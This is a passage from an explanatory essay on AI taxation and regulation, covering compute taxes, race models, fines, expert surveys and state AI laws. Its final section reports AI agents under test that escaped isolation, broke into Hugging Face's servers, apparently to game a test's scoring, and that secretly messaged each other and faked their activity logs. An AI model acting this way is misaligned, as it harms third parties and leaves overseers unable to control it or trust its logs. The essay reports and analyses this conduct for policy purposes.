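| 0.5 | Fall by about 30% | 13.6% |
| 1 | None | 10% |
| 2 | Double | 5.3% |

There is therefore a reason to support a compute tax if more capable systems will be much harder to control, and a reason to oppose it if they will be only slightly harder. There isn't much evidence about which is true. Jensen and colleagues note that researchers have studied how safety improves with compute far less than how performance does.

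Taxing only the compute used to improve performance would have the advantage of not raising the cost of safety work. But the same chips are used for both, and a developer would have an incentive to label as much of its work as possible "safety" to reduce its tax.

Jensen and colleagues also examine subsidies, which matter here because exempting some developers from a tax gives them the same kind of advantage. If one developer gets compute cheaply enough, its rivals can no longer compete, and it can afford to spend heavily on safety. The chance of a disaster then approaches zero. This works only if the developer relaxes once it is winning. One that also wanted advanced AI sooner for its own sake might not. (It would also leave a single company in control of the technology, which creates a danger of its own.)

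Smaller subsidies can also do harm. In one set of calculations, one of two developers paid half price for compute. When θ was high, subsidising the less productive developer was worse than subsidising the leader, because it narrowed the gap between them and gave both more reason to cut corners on safety. At the highest values of θ, it was safest to subsidise neither. Exempting small developers from a compute tax could have the same effect as subsidising the less productive developer.

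Even a subsidy for the more careful developer can raise the risk of disaster if its rival responds to falling behind by neglecting safety. Jensen and colleagues find that the subsidy reliably lowers the risk when only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival believes safety takes almost no effort. This result doesn't hold if every developer can cause a disaster.

Jensen and colleagues got these results by solving their model on a computer for many chosen values, and they do not claim to have proved them. Developers in the model also cannot quit the race, though a heavy tax might make some real developers quit.

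### Dangers that take time to discover

A government may not know which uses of AI are dangerous when it sets the tax. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector decides when to switch to a technology that improves quickly but may prove disastrous. People become more confident that the technology is safe with each year that passes without a disaster. If a disaster happens, some sectors cannot switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up chatbots even after finding that chatbots harmed learning.

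Companies in the model adopt the technology too early, because they ignore the part of the damage that falls on others. The tax that corrects this, as a share of a sector's output, is

μλη(δ − γ) / (ρ − g).

μ is the current estimate of the chance that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which such a disaster would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. δ is the yearly damage as a multiple of output, and γ is the part that companies would bear themselves. The bottom line converts future damage into present money: ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and g is the technology's growth rate.

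In their illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman set μ at 20%, λ at 5%, η at 50% and ρ at 4%. In a sector where the damage would be four times output and companies would bear half of it, the tax starts at 71% of output if the technology grows at 2.6% a year. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8% and the tax to 30%. If the technology grows at 3.8% a year, the initial tax is 500% of output, which amounts to a ban. Faster progress calls for more caution in this model because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. The best course is to take about 40 years to adopt the technology everywhere at the slower growth rate, and almost 60 at the faster one.

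A single tax rate for all sectors would often fail. It delays adoption, but the companies that expect the least damage to themselves still adopt the technology first, and they may be the ones that endanger other people most. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. They show that a government can improve on leaving companies alone by temporarily banning the technology only in the most dangerous sectors, and can do better still by combining the ban with a tax.

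Research on uncertain technologies also supports limits. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) study a regulator who doesn't know what a developer will learn about its technology. They find that the policy with the best guaranteed result puts no extra tax on research up to a fixed limit and allows none beyond it. Below the limit, the developer can still respond to what it discovers. The government doesn't have to find the right tax rate, but it does have to choose the limit.

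The case for delay is weaker if people learn about dangers only by using the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) makes this objection to Acemoglu and Lensman, who assume that learning takes time but does not require use. Suppose a technology brings $1 of benefit a year and has a 30% chance of also causing $4 of harm a year. The expected loss in the first year is 20 cents. But if a year of use reveals whether the technology is harmful, the government can withdraw it if it is, so the second year is worth 70 cents on average. Early adoption is then worthwhile, and a tax that discouraged it would delay the discovery.

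The second-year gain disappears if the government cannot withdraw the technology, and Gans accepts that this is a reason for caution. He is mainly concerned with harms such as misinformation and lost jobs, not with dangers where the first serious failure may be irreversible.

### When the harm exceeds the company's worth

A company cannot pay more in damages than it is worth, so the threat of damages may not deter it from risking a larger harm. This limit remains even if courts avoid the measurement problem by counting the harm after it has happened. If Anthropic, worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price, faced a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, it would expect to pay about $1.5 billion in damages, not $10 billion, and a training run worth $2 billion would still be profitable.

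The threat of damages is weaker still for small companies. Precautions that cut the chance of a catastrophe tenfold would save Anthropic $1.35 billion in expected damages, so it would pay $500 million for them. The same precautions would save a developer worth $10 billion only $9 million, so it would skip them, even though its model might be just as dangerous. To collect damages, victims would also need a court that still worked after the catastrophe, and they would have to prove which company caused it. Acemoglu and Lensman set aside charges imposed after a disaster, partly because companies may not believe the threat. By then companies would already have abandoned the technology wherever they could, so a charge would no longer change what they did.

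Compulsory insurance could make a small developer financially responsible for more harm than its own assets could cover. If the premium depended on the danger, it would fall when the developer took precautions. Because the insurer's own money would be at stake, it would also have a reason to inspect the developer. In the example, though, the developer would need about $556 billion of cover before the savings on its premium repaid the $500 million cost of precautions. That much cover is several times what insurers have paid out after any hurricane. The state could provide the cover instead, but it would need to estimate the chance of disaster to set the premium, as it would for a corrective tax.

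Bornstein and Bedi mention another possibility, a deposit that a developer would pay before releasing a model and get back with interest if the model caused no safety problems within a set time. The government would have the money even if the developer went bankrupt. But a developer that could lose only its deposit would ignore any harm beyond that amount. With a $100 billion deposit, it would have reason to spend at most $90 million on precautions that cut its chance of losing the deposit from 0.1% to 0.01%.

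Deposits and damages work better if smaller failures trigger them. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages when an accident shows that a developer risked something much worse. Suppose the same carelessness carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and a 10% chance of a lesser accident. A $100 billion penalty for the lesser accident would give the developer an expected penalty of $10 billion, the same as the corrective tax, and a company of Anthropic's size could afford the full $100 billion. The court would still have to judge how close the accident had come to a catastrophe, and the penalty would do nothing about dangers that don't cause a smaller accident first.

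### A government that lives on AI revenue

A corrective tax that works reduces its own revenue, so a government that needs the money may set it too low. In the original example, the correct tax on the careless run raises nothing because the developer cancels the run. A tax of $1.9 billion would raise $1.9 billion, because the developer would go ahead with the run and earn $100 million after tax, but everyone else would still face the full danger.

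A government that receives money from an industry can end up protecting it, as American states did with tobacco. In 1998 the largest cigarette companies agreed to pay the states billions of dollars a year to settle their lawsuits over the cost of treating smokers. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal against a verdict, and the company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states. The attorneys general of more than 30 states asked the court to reduce the bond.

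The settlement money did not stop states from acting against smoking. They kept raising cigarette taxes, and the share of American adults who smoke has fallen by more than half since the settlement. Faivre and Cen cite California's Proposition 56, which raised the tax in 2016 and spent some of the revenue teaching schoolchildren to avoid tobacco. But the harm from smoking was already well documented, and the states were paying to treat it. A government deciding whether to give up AI revenue to prevent a catastrophe that may never happen has less evidence to justify the loss.

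Governments already have a large stake in AI through shares. Global SWF, which tracks state-owned investors, estimates that sovereign wealth and public pension funds hold $2.2 trillion of stock in Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Tesla, according to The Standard's *US draws bulk of state owned investment in 2025*. A 10% fall in those shares would cost the funds $220 billion. The results of Norway's wealth fund, which began with oil money, now depend more on world share prices than on oil prices, The Next Web (2026) reports. The fund mostly follows share indexes, so it cannot easily protect itself against a fall in technology stocks, according to the German broadcaster DW.

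Investors were reminded of this danger in November 2026. The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026) reports that the seven companies lost more than $4 trillion in market value in about six weeks. Public funds had begun losing money earlier. Mint's *South Korea's Kospi crashes 48% from record high* (2026) reports that South Korea's National Pension Service shrank by 202 trillion won, about 11%, between the end of June and the end of September. Korean shares fell further afterwards.

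Investors worried mainly about debt and missing profits, but one analyst also blamed American voters' hostility to AI, including local ballot measures that restricted data centres. If he is right, restricting AI lowers the value of AI shares, and a government that owns them loses money by regulating. Under Senator Sanders's plan, a safety rule that lowered share prices by 10% would cut the fund's value by $700 billion and could reduce everyone's yearly payment by about $100. This does not prove that any government has weakened a rule to protect its investments.

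Supporters of AI taxes reply that the revenue can pay for inspectors and safety research. Faivre and Cen argue that AI laws depend on testing and enforcement capacity that governments have not yet built, and that governments struggle to compete with companies for experts. For 2026, Congress provided up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that works on testing advanced models. A 3% tax on Anthropic's revenue would raise that much in about a day and a half.

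The sum is so small that Congress could easily find it elsewhere. The stronger argument for using an AI tax is that, if the law reserved the money for oversight, it would arrive every year without a new political fight. The fees that tobacco companies pay towards their own regulation by the Food and Drug Administration are a precedent. The fee should depend on the cost of inspection, not on AI companies' sales, or the inspectors would lose part of their budget whenever they stopped a product.

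Tax-funded safety research could help even companies that would never pay for it themselves, although some companies might respond by spending less of their own money on safety. The research could also improve the tests that a corrective tax would need.

Faivre and Cen add that taxes have a practical advantage in the United States. Congress can pass a tax through a procedure called budget reconciliation, which requires only a simple majority in the Senate instead of the usual 60 votes. But the procedure excludes measures whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. A narrow majority might therefore be able to fund inspectors but not give them the power to stop a release.

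## The argument that governed AI companies are safer

Supporters of safety regulation argue that AI companies under enforced rules are less likely to cause a catastrophe than companies left alone. Their argument has four premises:

1. Competition makes developers take less care than the public would want.
2. A regulator can detect the lack of care.
3. Penalties, or the power to block a release, change what developers do.
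4. The side effects of the rules do not outweigh the gain in safety.

The argument needs all four premises, but each can be partly true. For example, a regulator might catch careless companies half the time, and whether that is enough depends on the penalty.

### Why competition reduces care

AI companies may need a regulator to make them careful, even though most companies would rather sell a safe product than a dangerous one. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that the safest choice and the most profitable one can differ, as they did for fossil fuel companies and the climate. The danger from future AI is also so uncertain that developers can easily persuade themselves they will find a solution in time.

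In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used a small mathematical model to study how competition affects the care AI developers take. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's score. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

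A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams, so it doesn't mind who wins when e is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e to it. The cost is the added danger in the races it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n when there are n teams. The gain and the cost balance at

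s = μ / (en),

and teams choose full safety if this comes to 1 or more. A larger μ makes everyone safer, because skill then counts for more than cutting corners. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 1, including two cases in which teams know more.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
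| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them both increase the danger here. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger also increases when teams know where they stand relative to each other. A leader that sees a rival close behind will cut its precautions to stay ahead. A team that doesn't know it is behind has no special reason to take extra risks.

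The percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on the assumptions that there is a single winner and that precautions always slow a company down. Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, published in late 2024, disputes the second assumption, saying that the company's safety research has repeatedly helped its AI research in general. To that extent, precautions slow a company less than they do in the model.

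A stronger objection is that companies might slow down without a regulator if they were frightened enough. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms face a common risk of disaster and choose how fast to advance. When the risk is low they race forever, but a high risk rules out racing. The companies would have to recognise that the risk was high, though, and they disagree about that. In this model, hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, whereas in the 2013 model ignorance of capabilities was safest. This is probably because the teams in the 2013 model choose only once. Firms that can keep adjusting their speed need to see whether a rival is holding back. A rule that made companies publish their capabilities might therefore help them slow down together, or might make a company think it had to hurry.

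Experiments with people support the link between competition and haste. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a similar game. A safe move advances a company by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5, but each unsafe move adds to the chance that the company loses everything at the end. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of stopping after each one. Participants in such games have far less at stake than the managers of a real developer, and no board or safety team to restrain them.

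### Two companies and a fine

A simpler game shows what a regulator would have to do. Two companies each choose to be careful or hasty, and the table gives one company's expected earnings in arbitrary units of money.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 5 | 2 |
| Company is hasty | 8 | 5 |

Each company earns 3 more by hurrying, whatever its rival does, so both hurry and earn 5 each. They would have earned the same if both had been careful, and everyone else would have been safer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes this as a collective action problem, in which every company spends less on safety than it would like and none gains an advantage. Promising each other to be careful would not solve the problem, because each company would still earn 3 more by breaking the promise.

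A fine can solve it if

fine × chance of detection > 3.

With a fine of 4 and a 50% chance of detection, a hasty company loses 2 on average and is still 1 better off than a careful one. At 90%, it loses 3.6 on average, so being careful is more profitable. The fine makes haste less profitable than care only when the chance of detection is above 75%. If the chance were 10%, the fine would have to exceed 30, which is three times the two companies' combined earnings.

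The regulator can also make the opposite mistake and fine a careful company. Suppose it fines 90% of hasty companies but also 20% of careful ones. Hurrying then raises a company's chance of a fine by only 70 percentage points. When the fine is 4, this adds 2.8 to the expected fine, which is too little to deter them, so both companies would go back to hurrying.

### Whether a regulator can see carelessness

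In 2024 Anthropic wrote that the public and lawmakers had no way to verify whether any AI company was following its own safety policy, or what its tests had found. Anthropic's policy requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain capability levels. The company proposed that the law require developers to publish such policies and their risk evaluations, with some way to check that the statements were true.

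Honest statements can still be wrong. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) warns of false negatives, in which a company's tests miss a danger and the company releases the model with too few safeguards. An inspector who relied on the same tests would miss the danger too. Inspectors might catch 90% of the companies that skipped a required step, such as hiring outside testers, but far fewer of those that completed every step carelessly.

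In the comments on *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a way to make carelessness easier to see. Each company would publish what its internal systems can do, what goals and limits they are supposed to have, and why it believes they have them. If the company's only reason was that it had trained the system to behave well and had seen no sign of deception, outsiders would at least know that it had no better argument. Publication would also make a secret project harder to run. The regulator would not need to know more than the company, because rival researchers could find the gaps.

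A 2023 forum post, *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*, predicts that companies will avoid costly reviews by presenting dangerous new models as minor updates to old ones, and compares this to Boeing's 737 MAX. One commenter replied that regulation had still made flying extremely safe overall. A rule could make this harder by requiring new tests whenever a model's measured abilities rise by a set amount, whatever the company calls the model.

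### Fines and blocked releases

A fine deters a rushed release only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain from releasing early. Suppose an early release would raise Anthropic's value by 3%, or $45 billion at its offer price. With a 50% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $90 billion, more than the company's yearly revenue. Legislatures might hesitate to set such a fine, and courts to impose it.

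The power to block a release can deter haste at lower rates of detection. A hasty company with a careful rival expects to earn 8. If the regulator catches half of hasty companies and their blocked models earn nothing, that falls to 4, less than the 5 the company would earn by being careful. But a short delay would cost the company much less than a permanent block. A block on release may also come too late, like the tests in Jayapal's charter.

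Companies may also obey the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. Bengio points out that teams of lawyers find loopholes in laws, and he expects a very capable AI system to find more. He would therefore give regulators broad principles, rather than rigid rules, to apply as the technology changes, as the American aviation regulator does. He also suggests that non-profit organisations could compete to design better tests for the regulator to use. Broad principles are harder to evade than detailed rules, but they make it harder for a company to know what conduct will lead to a penalty, and a penalty deters best when managers can foresee it.

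### A third company outside the law

The payoffs in the two-company game are the companies' expected winnings if they compete for a prize of 10 and a hasty company is four times as likely to win as a careful one. A third company, in a country without the law, would always hurry because nobody would fine it. The table includes this company and compares a race without any law to one in which the two regulated companies obey the law.

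| | Each regulated company expects | Outside company expects | Chance that a hasty company wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 3.3 | 3.3 | 100% |
| Law obeyed by two of three | 1.7 | 6.7 | 67% |

A fine of 4 with 90% detection still keeps both of the companies it covers careful, because haste is now worth at most 2.8 to them. But the company the fine doesn't cover wins two races out of three.

Suppose that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that the chance is 1% if the winner was careful and 10% if it was hasty. With two companies, the law cuts the danger from 10% to 1%. With a third company outside the law, it cuts the danger only to 7%. Because the law helps the outside company win, it increases the danger if that company's chance of causing a disaster exceeds 19%. The law helps more if any of the three companies can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins. At 10% for each hasty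 company and 1% for each careful one, the law cuts the total danger from 27% to 12%.

Companies could also move abroad. In *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, the writer 1a3orn imagines the United States shutting down its AI companies out of fear. Researchers leave for India and Australia, China continues its own work, and within four years AI is as advanced as before but controlled by countries that care less about safety. 1a3orn doesn't expect exactly this to happen, but thinks something like it could if fear drives policy.

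*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) agrees that regulation is hard to apply beyond a country's borders, and warns that officials might accept a greater than 10% chance of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. Bengio proposes a treaty, which would need a common interest and a way to verify compliance. The common interest is avoiding extinction. Verification could rely on chips, because software is easy to hide but very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and engineers might design them to run only code that both sides have approved. He accepts that this would fail if someone found a far cheaper way to train AI.

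Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that countries gain little by dropping safety rules to stay ahead, because the lead doesn't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He adds that clear rules can help companies innovate, although much of the research he cites is about environmental regulation. But the shrinking gap also supports the case against governed companies being safer, because if rivals can catch up in a year, a company outside the law can soon build whatever the regulated companies have delayed.

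### Rules that use up safety work

1a3orn also tells a story about Alice, who works on the safety team of an AI company. She is worried about a new model's abilities, which nobody has fully explored. But the regulator won't approve the model until it recognises faces with tattoos and piercings as well as the previous version did, so her manager orders her to fix the face recognition or lose her job. Everyone knows the law is out of date, but Congress hasn't begun to change it. In another story, a small laboratory cannot get permission to use enough chips for a harmless safety experiment, while defence contractors get permission easily because officials wrote the forms with such companies in mind.

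These examples are invented, but 1a3orn expects real ones to be common and compares them to the ethics committees that review research on human subjects. How much they matter depends on which staff do the compliance work. Suppose a developer has 100 safety researchers and 900 other staff, and compliance occupies 50 of them. If all 50 come from the safety team, half of its work stops. If they come evenly from across the company, the safety team loses five people and other departments lose 45. A commenter on *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* expected something closer to the even split, in which audits divert effort from making models more capable and slow the whole industry.

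Another commenter on the same post predicted that, as usual, much of the regulation would be wasteful, some harmful and a little useful. Because the stakes are so high, one good rule might be worth all the waste, but a bad rule can also do serious harm if it stops someone like Alice from finding the dangerous ability.

Anthropic would reduce the waste by having the regulator name the dangers a company must address and leave the details to the company. This would give Alice more freedom to work on what worries her, but it would also give a careless company more freedom to do very little. Anthropic would itself benefit from flexible rules.

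Licensing could also concentrate power. 1a3orn describes a scenario in which a law bans large models without a licence, in effect outlawing useful models that anyone can download. Everyone then has to buy AI from a few companies. Their profits double, and three of them end up producing most of what the United States manufactures. Defenders of regulation sometimes count fewer developers as an advantage, and fewer teams do reduce the danger in most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model. But that model leaves out what the winning team does with its power. Licensing might therefore reduce the risk of losing control of AI while raising the risk that someone uses it to seize power.

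### What governments want

The blogger Maxwell Tabarrok makes a more general case against regulation. The harm from a global catastrophe would fall mostly outside any one country's borders and after the next election, so he expects officials to neglect it, as he thinks they have neglected climate change and public debt. But officials have strong reasons to want powerful AI for their armed forces. He cites nuclear technology, where governments regulated civilian power so strictly that the industry stagnated, but raced one another to build weapons.

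Tabarrok doubts that campaigners can change this by explaining the danger. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman that he had called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant its effect on jobs. Even a successful campaign can backfire. In 1970, the American environmental movement won a powerful law requiring environmental reviews. Tabarrok says the law now exempts oil and gas projects but not solar or wind farms.

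A commenter called cousin_it found it odd to distrust governments because they look only to the next election and then trust companies that look only to the next quarter. Tabarrok replied that owners care about the distant future because it affects what they can sell their property for. A retiring farmer won't ruin the soil in his last season, since that would lower the price of the farm. The comparison works poorly for catastrophes because the farmer owns the soil he might ruin, while most of the people an AI disaster would hurt own no part of the company. Tabarrok accepts that companies' incentives are badly flawed but asks for a reason to believe that governments would improve them.

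Kokotajlo answered that supporters of regulation know it often goes wrong but think the danger without it is greater, much as a surgeon may operate on a patient who will probably die otherwise. He opposes a general increase in AI regulation and wants rules chosen for this particular danger. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, was less convinced. He argued that people who put the chance of catastrophe at 80% may accept almost any remedy, but someone who puts it at 10% has more to lose from a bad one. He added that governments might be worse than companies at making AI safe, or might use AI to build a totalitarian state. Wei Dai, who has arguably lived under totalitarianism, replied that advanced AI itself makes such a state more likely, and that he supports a pause partly for that reason.

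About 0.7% of people die each year. Matthew Barnett argued that if advanced AI would soon prevent those deaths, a one-year pause would have to cut the chance of human extinction by at least 0.7 percentage points to save more people alive today than would die because of the delay. Kokotajlo guessed that a pause at the right moment would cut the danger by ten points or more. Barnett did not believe the effect could be that large, because he put the total danger at not much above 10%, but he found a reduction of at least 0.7 points plausible. This calculation assumes that AI would end nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived, so a pause would probably cause fewer deaths than it implies. It also leaves out future generations, and counting them would strengthen the case for a pause.

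### Whether weak rules are worth having

Many of the rules legislators are most likely to pass are mild, such as requirements that companies run safety tests, publish their safety policies, report incidents and protect employees who speak out. Even campaigners who want a worldwide ban on superintelligence doubt that such rules would do much to prevent loss of control. A dangerous system may still behave well during tests, and a company that only has to publish a policy can publish one that commits it to nothing.

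Mild rules might still prepare governments to impose stronger ones. An AI system may do something alarming before any system causes a catastrophe, and governments might then act, but only if they find out. An employee with legal protection is more likely to tell them, and a company that must publish its test results cannot easily hide a bad one. A government that has already trained inspectors and recorded who owns the largest data centres could also impose a pause sooner. These benefits depend on getting a warning in time, which is not guaranteed.

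Weak rules could also make strong ones less likely if politicians concluded that they had already dealt with the problem. Psychologists have studied whether people who agree to a small request become more willing to agree to a larger one. Beaman and colleagues reviewed those experiments in 1983 and found mixed results, sometimes showing the opposite effect. Requests to individuals are also a poor guide to what a legislature will do. Anthropic raised a related worry that support for necessary rules would suffer if the public came to associate preventing catastrophe with burdensome or illogical ones.

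Campaigners also have limited time, so working on a weak bill leaves them less time for a strong one. This objection is strong when a group would have to write and promote the weak bill itself, but weak when the group only has to endorse a bill already before a legislature.

### What a panel of experts thought

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a RAND study of which measures might give developers a reason to be more careful. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can change their answers after seeing how the group responded. Over three rounds in January and February 2025, the researchers asked 24 American experts in AI technology and policy to judge the desirability and feasibility of 11 categories of legal and policy measures.

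The experts were not optimistic. Most categories came out as uncertain on both counts, and doubts about feasibility grew from round to round. The two most promising categories were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. The least promising included mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may do what. The experts also thought Congress and federal agencies were unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

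This is awkward for the safety argument, because the measures the panel rated worst are the ones that force a careless company to change. The ratings don't show that those measures would fail if a government enforced them, since an expert may rate a rule poorly because they think no legislature will pass it. The panel was also small, entirely American, and answered before the events of 2026.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a larger Delphi study, offers more support for binding rules. It surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, and they placed competition between developers among the five risks with the most severe expected harms. Slattery, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that competition leaves laboratories and governments with little reason to slow down or invest enough in safety, so laws and treaties may become necessary. The two studies addressed different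 questions, so their results are compatible, and binding rules may be both necessary and unlikely.

Romanosky and colleagues recommend starting with measures that don't need the federal government, such as well-designed disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers who look for dangers in companies' models. Both would make carelessness easier to detect. In the two-company game, each company still gains 3 by ignoring voluntary standards, so these would work only if customers, investors or insurers punished a hasty company by more than that. RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit* examines how businesses and civil society could create such pressure through markets. Like a regulator, they would first have to find out which developers are careless, because customers can't avoid those developers without knowing who they are.

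## What AI rules have done so far

The experts in RAND's study doubted that Congress would adopt comprehensive rules for AI, and it has not passed any yet. The European Union and several American states have passed laws. These had an early test in the summer of 2026, when AI agents run by leading developers broke into other organisations' computers. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision.)

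### The main rules and their fines

| Rule | Who is covered | What it requires | Maximum penalty | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Makers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ calculations | Documentation; for the largest models also testing, security and reports of serious incidents | 3% of yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines possible only since August 2026 |
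| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties falling on those with over $500 million in revenue | A published safety framework, a report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation | State officials decided that the July attack did not have to be reported |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, as in California | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | Takes effect in January 2027 |
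| White House Accord | The six companies that signed it | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | None | No court can enforce it |

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which defines a reportable incident in the same words as the laws of California and New York. None of these rules makes a developer get permission before it releases a model. SB 53 doesn't specify how safe a model must be. According to a California Assembly analysis, developers only have to describe whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, defined as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 doesn't require outside audits either, although California passed separate auditing laws in 2026.

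The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine developers up to 3% of their revenue from the previous financial year. When the Commission gained this power on 2 August 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year, and 3% of that is about $2 billion. The largest possible fine would have been far smaller, because it would have been based on the previous year's revenue, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue grew twelvefold between 2025 and 2026. In California the fine for a violation is at most $1 million, which OpenAI took in about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

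In the earlier example, an early release was worth $45 billion to Anthropic. Neither fine would deter a company that expected to gain so much, even if it were certain to be caught. The Commission can also require a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, which might cost it more than the fine.

President Trump signed the White House Accord on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. He called it morally binding. A company that ignored it would risk its reputation and perhaps the president's goodwill.

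### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a public platform for AI models and data. In July 2026 its staff discovered that an AI agent had broken into its servers. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack computer systems and had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another and from the internet. The agents found a way to exchange messages and get online, and about 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

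METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, investigated the attack with Redwood Research, another research group. Mission Local says the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test, but METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how it was scored. Neither motive involves hostility to Hugging Face, but the attack is a small example of loss of control, in which agents attacked a company that had no part in the test.

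Hugging Face detected the intrusion before any regulator did, and stopped it without help days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to the public broadcaster KQED. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted its part five days later.

OpenAI may have had no legal duty to tell anyone. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, go through the four kinds of incident that developers must report under the three state laws. Three of them require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth requires all of the following:

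1. The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
2. It did so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.
3. The way it did so demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena thought the attack might meet the first two conditions, because the agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and the test was meant to measure hacking on set tasks, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The third condition was the hardest to meet, because the attack cost little and injured nobody, let alone killed 50 people.

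California's officials reached a firmer conclusion. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". METR's report, published later that month, described agents that had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This strengthens the case that the agents were deceptive, but it doesn't settle whether the attack demonstrated a higher risk of catastrophe.

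The law's requirement is circular here, because a government needs a report to find out whether a model deceived its developer, but the developer has to report only if the model did. Even a compulsory report would have contained little more than the date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report anything unexpected that reveals dangerous abilities or a security failure, before it causes harm. They also warn against making reports depend on a company's own risk assessments unless the law sets a minimum standard for those assessments, because otherwise a company could avoid reporting by assessing less.

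SB 53 also covers models that a developer uses only internally. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the emergency office's page on the law, says that large developers must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries might have warned the state that OpenAI was working with a more powerful unreleased model, but they would not have alerted anyone to an attack in progress.

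The other laws did not help either. New York's had not taken effect, and the European Commission could not fine a developer until about three weeks after the attack.

### What the investigators agreed not to ask

Most of what the public knows about the attack comes from OpenAI and the investigators it let in. METR and Redwood could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had noticed irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that they also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

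These limits matter for the argument that governed companies are safer, because its second premise is that a regulator can detect a lack of care. The investigators learned a great deal about how the agents behaved, but not whether OpenAI's managers had been careless, which a penalty would have to depend on. OpenAI deserves some credit for letting outsiders investigate when it probably didn't have to. But a company that can choose the investigators' questions will tend to leave out the ones most likely to get it fined.

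In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down. SB 53, the compromise a year later, was less strict. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack, and a former OpenAI employee estimated that it would have advanced state policy by about two years.

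An auditor might have noticed that the agents were poorly isolated, or might have visited in March and found nothing wrong. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing California's SB 1047. Khanna still thinks the federal government should regulate AI instead.

### Other incidents and what followed

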